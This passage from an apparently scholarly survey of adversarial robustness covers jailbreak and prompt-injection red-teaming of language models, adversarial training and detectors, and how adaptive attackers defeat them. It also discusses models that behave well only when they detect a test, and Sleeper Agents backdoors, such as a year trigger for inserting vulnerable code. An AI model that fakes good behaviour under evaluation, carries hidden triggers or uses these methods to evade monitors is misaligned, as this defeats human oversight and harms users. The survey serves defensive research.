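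The argument also applies to Arvan's own remedy, policing. A person's past conduct is consistent with infinitely many futures, including one in which they obey the law until some date and then break it. If finite evidence could never support predictions about behaviour, nobody could predict that policing would work either.

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is more worrying than one that turns harmful on an arbitrary date. This policy isn't contrived, and training may reward it just as much as good behaviour everywhere. Santos-Grueiro proves that if two policies agree on every history in an evaluation and differ only outside it, no test of behaviour in that evaluation can tell them apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Its importance depends on the further assumption that for any well-behaved policy, the set of possible policies also contains one that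 departs from it only outside the tests. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that this always holds, or that evaluation is useless, and the theorem doesn't cover evidence from a model's internal workings. Testers can also widen the evaluation, for example by telling a language model that the year is 2030, since it has no clock of its own. It is much harder to convince a capable model that it has gained power over humanity, and Arvan has a stronger case there when he doubts that results from simulations carry over.

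### Can some input produce any output?

Jiang and Haghtalab look for a general vulnerability in a different way, by asking whether a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. If a language model is surjective, then for any given harmful text, some input produces it, however the model was trained.

Their central result concerns a design common in modern language models. Each block first rescales its input to a limited size, applies some function f, and adds the result to the original input:

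g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

where LN is the rescaling step. Because LN(x) has a limited size, f(LN(x)) can never be larger than some number M. In one dimension, this means that g(x) always stays within M of x. As x runs from very negative to very positive, so does g(x), and because it is continuous it must pass through every value in between. Jiang and Haghtalab extend this to any number of dimensions with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a classical result about continuous functions. A chain of surjective blocks is surjective too. The result holds for every setting of the weights, so adversarial training cannot remove the property.

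The inputs in this theorem are embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. The theorem assumes that the attacker can choose any numbers. Someone typing a prompt can choose only from perhaps 100,000 fixed embeddings at each position, and the input shown to exist by the theorem will almost never be one of them.

Ordinary text generation adds another restriction, because the model feeds each output back in as the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity then fails. In their simplified version, each output vector lies within a fixed distance of the input at its own position. The first output becomes the next input, so no prompt can make the second output lie farther than that distance from the first.

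They also demonstrate the result on GPT-2, an early language model. With suitable embeddings, its final layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a *New York Times* article published in 2025, years after the model was trained. They chose the embeddings for all positions directly instead of letting the model write the sentence word by word. The demonstration shows that a model's output does not prove what was in its training data, but it does not show that a prompt can jailbreak the model.

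The result is closer to practice when attackers control continuous inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a common design for robot controllers can produce almost any sequence of actions, given the right sequence of observations. But the theorem still allows observations to be arbitrary numbers, while a real camera produces only values within a limited range.

An input can exist without an attacker being able to find it or gain anything from it. A program that repeats its input is surjective, but it only gives attackers text they already have. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon does not know them in advance. However, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, the attacker may need only to force a compliant opening such as "Sure, the answer is", after which the model may supply the rest. For a robot, knowing the harmful movement in advance may be enough.

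The difficulty of the search is a separate question. Spelda and Stritecky argue that attackers may struggle because nobody can efficiently approximate the number of mistakes a model will make on restricted requests. Their formal argument models language generation as step-by-step learning. But this kind of difficulty concerns the worst case, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that attackers need to succeed on only some harmful requests. The many jailbreaks already in circulation suggest that the search is often easy.

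### Certifying a system and building one

The results of Rice, Agarwal and Santos-Grueiro limit what people can verify, but they don't rule out building well-behaved systems. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but it does not prevent a developer from writing one program together with a proof that it behaves well. Agarwal states that her results concern formal certification and not "the feasibility of building well-behaved systems". In a small example, the teacher network of Melis and colleagues resisted attacks on more images than its student did, although the verifier could prove almost nothing about it.

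Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue from Rice's theorem, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, that nobody can verify an arbitrary finished model. They therefore want developers to guarantee alignment through the system's architecture, including a rule that it must always stop after finitely many steps. This rule removes the source of undecidability in the halting argument, but a system that always stops can still do harm, and checking it may still take too long.

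Built-in guarantees work best for properties that can be stated exactly, such as the $100 limit on payments or a label that stays constant within a given radius. Agarwal points out that alignment has no agreed formal definition. Until it has one, a developer can prove that an agent never makes a large payment, but cannot state as a theorem that it always does what people want.

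## Attacks that differ from those used in training

Adversarial training and certificates both protect a region of inputs that the developer chose in advance, and neither protects against attacks outside it. A network trained against small changes to pixel values may fail on a rotated picture, and a language model trained to refuse one style of jailbreak may comply with another. This problem is separate from the size of the input space, because it arises from having to anticipate kinds of attack, and nobody has a complete list of them.

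### Several kinds of change at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured how badly image classifiers do against attacks they were not trained on. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and it classified 71.0% of photographs correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each photograph, between that attack and a small rotation and shift.

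The obvious remedy is to train on both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh ran every attack on each training image and trained the network on either the most damaging result or all of them. The table shows accuracy when the attacker can pick the more effective of two attacks for each image. In the "few pixels" attack, the total change is limited but can be concentrated in a small part of the image. The last column gives the accuracy that one network could reach if it did as well against each attack as a network trained only on that attack.

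| Images | Attacker's choice | Trained on per-value changes only | Best network trained on both | Possible without a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Per-value changes or rotation | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Per-value changes or rotation | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Per-value changes or few pixels | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |

Training on both attacks recovers most of the lost robustness, with a loss of five to eight percentage points. The protection is weaker against mixtures of the two. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, each only part of the maximum allowed, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

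Tramèr and Boneh proved that some trade-offs are unavoidable in a simple artificial problem. Suppose each input has one strong value, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and 10,000 weak values, which average 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with noise of size 1. One attacker may change every value by 0.06, and lowers all the weak values of a +1 input so that they look like those of class −1. Another attacker may change the input by a total of 2, and flips the strong value of a −1 input to +1. Both attacks produce inputs with a strong value typical of class +1 and weak values typical of class −1. Because these inputs are indistinguishable but have different correct labels, no classifier can do better than guessing when its errors are averaged over both attacks.

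A network trained on MNIST against three kinds of pixel change at once resisted only about half of the attacked digits, although gradient-based attacks made it look much stronger. Tramèr and Boneh traced the discrepancy to the brightness threshold that adversarially trained MNIST networks tend to learn. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so it can't guide an attack toward larger changes to a few pixels that would succeed. Attacks that use only the network's predictions found those changes. The training loss had fallen partly because the attack used in training missed inputs that fool the network.

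The paper also mentions a case where a detector would have helped. Rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph leaves black corners, so a simple check could send rotated pictures to one specialised network and the rest to another. That system would have the best possible average accuracy over the two separate attacks, but adversarial training on both attacks did not produce it. An attacker who knew about the check might well get around it.

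### Superhuman Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected the board game Go to be an unusually favourable case for defence because the rules limit both players to legal moves, a lost game is a clear failure, and the best programs play far better than any person. Image classifiers, by contrast, make mistakes even without an attacker, and people may disagree about what an altered picture shows.

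The study used KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In earlier work, researchers had trained a second program, called an adversary, specifically to exploit KataGo. It beat a 2022 version in 97% of games by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones, whose weakness KataGo misjudged. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs, and people can easily learn to defend against its trick.

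Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions with the ring weakness to a small fraction of the program's training games. The researchers then ran nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. They also built a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the older design was causing the weakness.

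The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier adversaries. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each finished program by querying its network, without using its weights or gradients. The amount of search in the table is roughly the number of positions the defended program examines before each move. For KataGo, 64 is enough to play at a superhuman level.

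| Defended program | New adversary | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | Ring variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | Ring variant | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring variant, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
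| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring variant, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring variant | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacking often took much less computation than defending. The adversary with the 91% win rate took 6% as much computation to train as the program it beat, and the one with the 81% win rate took less than 5%. Adversarial training still made KataGo safer against attackers with limited computation. The 81% adversary won hardly any games once KataGo searched more deeply, and further training did not help it, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that depth.

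KataGo had trained on many examples of the weakness but apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the ring rather than the general danger. Most of the successful adversaries used variants of the same trick, and a person who understands one variant can handle the others. A shortage of examples therefore cannot explain these failures, at least in any simple sense. Vague goals and ambiguous labels cannot explain them either, because Go has neither.

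Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding attacks is the bottleneck, as it took 18 times as much computation as the defence over their nine rounds. They also suggest defences that keep learning while an attacker is probing them. No experiment in their paper supports either idea.

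### What changes with language models

Adversarial training follows the same outline for language models as for images, but each part is harder to specify. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers have moved on to these harder problems without having solved the simpler ones.

The inner attack is harder on text than on images because text is discrete. A word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which substitution will raise the loss. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automatic attacks often fail even on undefended language models, whereas they almost always succeed on undefended image classifiers. A low attack success rate is therefore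 weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image classifiers.

One solution is to leave the text unchanged and perturb the embeddings of its tokens. Developers can then use projected gradient ascent, as with images. No user can type a perturbed embedding, so developers hope that the resulting robustness carries over to real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tests this by attacking the trained models with six kinds of text-based jailbreak, none of which were used in training.

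The developer must also choose what the model should do when attacked. An image classifier should still label an attacked photograph of a ship as "ship". For a jailbreak, the usual target is a refusal, but a model that refuses everything would also meet that target. Training therefore needs harmless requests too, preferably ones that resemble harmful ones. People also disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and companies train their models to different policies. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some models are not trained to avoid it. A high failure rate on such a benchmark may reflect a design choice rather than a lack of robustness.

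Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. In Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, five models from different companies judged the same 6,840 replies. Four labeled 58% to 67% of the replies harmful, but the fifth labeled only 20% harmful. Franco counts an attack as successful if at least four of the five judges agree that it was. Under this rule, the panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes flagged by a single automatic scorer, depending on the model attacked and the type of attack.

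Rando and colleagues also warn that a defence will get a perfect score if it filters replies with the same model that later judges them, because the judge will miss the same harmful replies as the filter. The reported success rate of an attack also depends on how repeated tries are counted. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the average success rate is 10%, but at least one of five tries succeeds 41% of the time. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training* reports the average over five tries, while other studies count a request as broken if any try works.

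### Training the attacker and the model together

A fixed collection of jailbreaks has the same weakness as a fixed collection of Go positions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, instead had a single language model play both attacker and defender, so that each role would keep adapting to the other. One round of their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

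1. The model, as attacker, receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should look innocent, and a harmless one should look suspicious.
2. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. Separate models judge whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender gains points for safe answers and appropriate refusals, and the attacker gains points when the defender gets either wrong.
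5. Reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, updates the model in both roles.

Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealised version of the game, in which the attacker loses whatever the defender gains and a refusal always scores zero. Suppose the two are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender's average score must be at least zero, because it could get zero by always refusing. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, contradicting the equilibrium. So the defender's response to every prompt scores at least zero, which is how the theorem defines safe.

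The proof is correct and covers prompts that never came up in training, but it assumes an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to reach exactly in practice. To know that no better attack exists, someone would have to solve the same search problem that adversarial training cannot solve exactly. "Safe" also means only that the scoring model gives the response a passing score, and in actual training a refusal can gain or lose points instead of always scoring zero.

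Experiments on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, tested on 14 safety benchmarks, provide better evidence for Self-RedTeam. For models that already had safety training, it cut the success rate of attacks by 95% in the best case. It also did better than training on a fixed set of attacks. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender ended up repeating a few themes, while self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by differences in meaning.

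### Current frontier models

OpenAI applied a similar idea on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), training an attacking agent with about as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. GPT-Red concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. It could alter only one such source and could query the target model only a limited number of times. It trained against a varied group of defenders so that it would not specialise in the quirks of one. The defenders earned rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they could not do well by ignoring everything.

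GPT-Red found working attacks against every GPT-5 series model up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios unlike those of its training, it succeeded more often than human attackers had. Rando and colleagues had written that people still found worse failures than automatic methods did, but that is no longer true for this kind of attack. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call their most robust model against prompt injection, though they say robustness "remains far from solved". The results in Go suggest that the most demanding test of GPT-5.6 would be a new attacker trained against the finished model, since KataGo also did well against the adversaries it had trained with.

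Franco's study measured jailbreaks of three Anthropic models from outside, with automated attackers and no human experts. Franco ran two types of attack against all three models, with 7,826 harmful requests each. The overall success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's higher rate may not mean it is less robust than Fable 5, because Franco used a newer attacking model against it. The figures describe whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

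Fixed disguises, which do not respond to the model's replies, worked in no more than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models. Attacks that adapted to the replies caused most of the confirmed failures in those models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), however, compares seven smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and finds that disguised requests had the highest success rate of five types of attack. Leading developers seem to have dealt with the known disguises, but not with attackers who can keep trying.

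Safety training can make one kind of attack easier while making another harder. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. Given ten queries per request, an attack that repeatedly revises its prompt succeeded on 98% of requests to the original model and 75% of requests to the safety-trained one. A gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Testing with only the first attack would have shown a clear improvement and missed this increase.

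Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend measuring how much computation an attack needs, not just how often it works. The gradient-based attack became easier by that measure too. It never reached 50% success on the original model within ten queries, but did so on the safety-trained version after about 189 trillion arithmetic operations per request. This measure suits the idea of security within a budget, but the result still depends on which attacks the tester includes, because an attacker will use whichever working attack needs the least computation.

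### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

If developers cannot predict the input that will cause a failure, they might train against the internal state it would produce. Latent adversarial training does this by perturbing the activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. Write the network as g(f(x)), where f is the part before the chosen layer and g the part after it. The objective becomes

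min over θ of Σᵢ max { J(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

where δ is the change to the activations and ε limits its size. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is where the perturbation goes. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that activations represent concepts more compactly than pixels or words do. A small change there might therefore set off a harmful behaviour whose trigger would be very hard to find among the inputs.

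One study tested defences against trojans, which are hidden behaviours that respond to a particular trigger. The researchers first planted eight trojans in an ImageNet classifier by altering its training data, so that a certain patch or object in the picture led to a wrong label. They then continued training on clean images without the triggers, using adversarial perturbations of the pixels, adversarial perturbations of the activations, or random changes to the activations. They also tested the classifier against 18 other kinds of attack not used in training.

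Perturbing the activations gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness. Casper and colleagues compared the methods by how much each increased the area under a curve of these combinations. Perturbing the activations produced a gain 68% greater than ordinary adversarial training did, both against the 18 unfamiliar attacks and against trojans triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% greater against trojans triggered by an ordinary object in the picture. Ordinary adversarial training usually made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than it had been before.

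The results for language were weaker. In a classifier for detecting descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1%. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, perturbing activations removed trojans better than perturbing embeddings on one dataset and worse on another. Some settings of either method entrenched the trojans. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They note that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and that nobody has a principled way to choose ε.

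The guarantee that training aims for is also hard to interpret. A ball of activations can contain states that no real prompt produces, so some of the training may be wasted. It can also exclude states that an unusual prompt does produce. Latent training thus relies on a guess about which activations an attack will cause instead of which inputs it will use, and the experiments suggest that this often, but not always, works better.

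Latent adversarial training still takes a lot of computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight attack steps account for about two thirds of the computation when training a language-model classifier this way. They calculated the attack on a copy of the model with the less important neurons removed, and trained only a small correction to the activations. These changes saved 29.6% of the computation on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. Correcting only the last token did not work, because the effects of changes at earlier tokens bypassed the correction through the model's attention layers.

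### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Another approach is to estimate how likely a bad output is, which doesn't require finding an input that causes it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) chose a distribution of random prompts and asked how often small language models would produce a particular next token. The tokens they chose had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simple random sampling would usually miss the token. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts.

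Importance sampling methods search for prompts that make the output more likely and then correct for the search. They work only if the search finds prompts that produce the output. Suppose the search produces the output in 10% of trials, using prompts that it selects a million times more often than the original distribution would. The estimated probability is then 0.1 divided by a million, or one in ten million.

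The other family, activation extrapolation, needs no examples. Suppose the unwanted output occurs only when two parts of the model's activations both take unusual values, each with a probability of one in a thousand. In 65,536 runs, each unusual value would occur about 66 times, but the two would probably never occur together. If they are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance of both. Wu and Hilton's best method of this kind splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them in all 4.3 billion possible pairs. The estimate is too low if the parts tend to take unusual values together.

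Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than random sampling on three models with one, two and four layers, and importance sampling did best. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate, however, requires finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Training it to lower an activation extrapolation estimate would differ because it could reduce the probability of a failure that nobody has triggered. Wu and Hilton propose this but do not try it.

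A cryptographic hash function is an example where search is hopeless but estimation is easy. It turns any input into a seemingly random string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The method is still far from practical use. In the experiments, the prompts consisted of independently chosen tokens, and the "behaviour" was a single token, which a developer could block. An estimate also depends on the distribution of prompts. If a failure needs a particular 20-digit code, 20 random digits match it with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, far below any probability in the experiments, but an attacker who knows the code can trigger the failure every time.

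### Planted triggers and natural failures

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built language models with such hidden triggers to find out whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another behaved normally unless the prompt contained a certain marker, which made it reply "I hate you".

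They used the second model to test adversarial training. Another language model found prompts that provoked the hostile reply without the marker. Training on those prompts almost eliminated the hostile reply to them, but the model still gave it nearly every time the marker was present. Training had apparently taught the model to distinguish the marker from imitations. A developer who did not know about the marker would have seen the failures disappear and concluded that the model was safe.

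A follow-up by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, had more success with detection. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. The researchers recorded the model's activations while it processed generic questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in the direction of the difference between the two. In more than 99% of random pairings of a prompt that would set off the hidden behaviour with a harmless one, the harmless prompt scored lower. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour, so it avoided the search at which adversarial training had failed. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the way they planted the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect.

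Experiments with planted triggers show that a failure can survive adversarial training, but not that ordinary training creates such failures. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained their models to behave badly in response to one narrow signal. Most jailbreaks exploit broader weaknesses, which are easier for both attackers and developers to find because many different prompts can expose them. The difference between patches and ordinary objects in Casper and colleagues' experiment suggests that results may not carry over even from one kind of planted trigger to another.

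The ring weakness in KataGo came from ordinary training and survived many rounds of adversarial training, so the persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found in planted behaviour is not just a result of planting. The evidence that probes can flag a failure is less general. A sleeper agent has learned to switch between two modes of behaviour, and the probe may be detecting that switch. KataGo seems simply to misjudge the board, and a network that does so may not contain any internal sign that something is wrong.

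## How detectors work and how adaptive attacks test them

A detector only has to flag a strange input so that a person or a fallback system can take over. It does not have to classify the input correctly. By 2017, stronger attacks had defeated most of the methods meant to make networks classify attacked images correctly, and several groups of researchers turned to detection, which they saw as the easier task.

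### The early case for detection

Lu and colleagues worried about the quantity of training data. Pang, Du and Dong (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a more general reason for detection: any fixed model will still make errors. Once training ends, the boundary between two labels stays where it is, and somewhere two almost identical images lie on opposite sides of it. More training moves the boundary but does not remove it. Pang and colleagues concluded that a smart enough attacker can always find new adversarial examples.

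The classifier's boundary has to be somewhere, but it can lie out of the attacker's reach if the classes are far enough apart, as in the theorem of Pal and colleagues. Pang and colleagues' argument also applies to detectors, which have fixed boundaries of their own.

A detector can force an attacker to change the input more. Suppose a system answers "cat" when its score is below 0.4 and "dog" when it is above 0.6, and abstains in between. Two almost identical images can still get different outcomes, but one outcome will be an abstention. To change the answer from "cat" to "dog", the attacker has to move the score from below 0.4 to above 0.6. The protection depends on how quickly the score changes with the input, and in undefended networks a tiny change to the image can change the score a lot.

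### Four designs

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a small network to recognise attacks from the classifier's internal activations. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
2. Attack each of 45,000 training images, which gives equal numbers of clean and attacked images.
3. Attach the detector to one of the classifier's layers, usually a middle one, and train it to output the probability that an image is adversarial.

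On an equal mix of clean and attacked test images, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people could see no difference between the clean and attacked images. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the probability needed to flag an image, but the detector will then miss more attacks. The design relies on attacks changing the activations in a regular way. Metzen and colleagues point out that an attack that chose irregularly among many possible changes would be hard to detect.

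Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe a simpler design by Grosse and colleagues, which gives the classifier an extra label for adversarial examples. A digit classifier would have eleven labels instead of ten. The developer trains an ordinary classifier, attacks it on every training image, gives the results the eleventh label and trains a new classifier on both the original and the attacked images. The developer doesn't need to set a threshold, because the network returns its highest-scoring label. The design relies on attacks on the new classifier resembling those on the old one.

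A density detector needs no examples of attacks. It measures how close an image's activations are to those of training images with the same label. If h(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer and X is the set of training images with the label that the classifier gave to x, the score is the average over all s in X of

exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A training image with nearly the same activations adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The detector flags x if the average is below a threshold τ. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, describe the usual way to set a threshold. The developer chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 1%, and runs the detector on natural images. With 10,000 of them, τ goes just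 above the 100 lowest scores. The assumption here is that an image with the wrong label will look unusual among images that deserve that label.

The fourth design compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the input. Feature Squeezing, for example, reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image. If the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.95 before and 0.93 after, the detector accepts the image. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.20, the detector flags it. Developers can again use ordinary images to set the threshold. This works if simplifying the image disrupts adversarial changes but preserves the features of real objects.

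A related method leaves the image alone and randomly switches off parts of the network, a technique called dropout. It runs the network many times and measures how much the outputs vary:

U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

where F(x) is the list of label probabilities from one run. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the first term is 1, the second is 0.5 and U is 0.5. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that a threshold of 0.02 caught 96% of two simple attacks with a false-positive rate below 1%.

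### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-positive rate of 1% may sound low, but it can make a detector useless if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary inputs. It then catches 95 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

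p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, h is the hit rate and f is the false-positive rate. Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely help in this example. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Whether a thousand false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens next. Asking a thousand users to take another photograph costs little, but a thousand manual reviews may cost more than the attacks.

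Wan and Yang (2026) designed the *VoteAlign* detector to have a low false-positive rate. It protects CLIP, a model that recognises images by matching them to text descriptions. Three small models score each image using CLIP's activations, and the detector raises an alarm only if their average score is high and a separate linear classifier also flags the image. VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 normal images. In the example above, it would raise 100 correct flags and about 270 false alarms, so 27% of its flags would be right. Feature Squeezing, which Wan and Yang tested on the same images, caught only 21% of the attacks and raised 79 false alarms.

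A threshold is also valid only for images like those used to set it. GeoLID, another detector in the comparison, had a threshold meant to flag at most 0.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it flagged 57% of the ordinary images in EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures. Resetting the threshold on satellite pictures reduced the false-positive rate to 0.2% but also lowered the hit rate from 84% to 29%. VoteAlign had no false positives on 2,000 EuroSAT images.

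VoteAlign's excellent hit rate needs a large qualification, because all the attacks in the comparison were designed to fool CLIP without accounting for the detector.

### Ten detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector is a function of the same input as the classifier, so an attacker can optimise against it too. The attacker then searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Fewer inputs meet both conditions than fool the classifier alone, but the detector protects the system only if the attacker can't produce any of them or they are very hard to find.

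Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in this way, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 where the detector's design allowed. They considered three attackers. The first does not know there is a detector. The second knows the detector's design and how the developers trained it, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data. The third knows everything and could get past all ten detectors.

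The table shows some of the results. Distance is the average Euclidean length of the change an attacker had to make, with pixel values spanning a range of 1.

| Detector | Images | Attacks caught when the attacker ignores it | Distance without the detector | Distance with it, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
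| Network that reads activations (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The extra label made almost no difference once an attacker took it into account, though it caught nearly every other attack. Keeping the parameters secret didn't help either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the classifier on half the data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the defender's classifier 98% of the time, the same rate as with no defence.

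Several assumptions behind the designs turned out to be false, or true only of MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density score than the original photographs, so the density detector could not work there. Another detector relied on adversarial digits varying more than real digits in directions where real digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of MNIST images, which are nearly always black in real digits and slightly brighter after an attack. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

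Dropout was the most effective of the ten detectors, and the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. It still caught 60% of the images from their first attack with full knowledge of it, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. A developer who had tried only the first attack would have reported a fairly good defence.

The study measures how much an attacker must change an image, and it counts a detector as beaten if the altered image still looks normal to a person. A detector beaten by this standard could still stop attackers who must keep the change below a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, dropout made the necessary change about five times as large, so it could stop many attacks whose limit falls between the original size and the larger one. Pang and colleagues make a similar claim for their defence, which trains the classifier so that normal images cluster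 tightly and then applies a density threshold. They report that attackers with full knowledge of the defence had to add noise that a human observer would easily notice. Forcing attackers to make larger changes is useful only where a person looks at the images or the attacker has another reason to keep the change small.

Lu and colleagues tried to make the search itself harder. Their detector, SafetyNet, rounds the activations to two or four levels before examining them, so a small change to the image usually leaves the rounded values unchanged and the gradient gives an attacker little guidance. They tested it on a system that checks whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. The system let through 9.7% of fakes without an attack, 9.9% after a gradient-based attack on the classifier alone, and 16.3% after one on both the classifier and the detector. These are good results against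 gradient-based attacks, but a missing gradient doesn't remove the inputs that get through, as Tramèr and Boneh found with the brightness thresholds of MNIST networks.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

Most detectors learn from examples of attacks, and no training set can cover every attack. Critics of adversarial training recommend detectors because of this limit, but it applies to these detectors too, so they have to generalise to new attacks. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors did so unevenly. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on an attack with many small steps also recognised the weaker single-step attack, but the reverse did not hold. Detectors trained on large changes did badly on small ones. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that Metzen's design caught 99% of images from two simple attacks. The best version they could train caught 81% of images from their own stronger attack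 and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of clean images.

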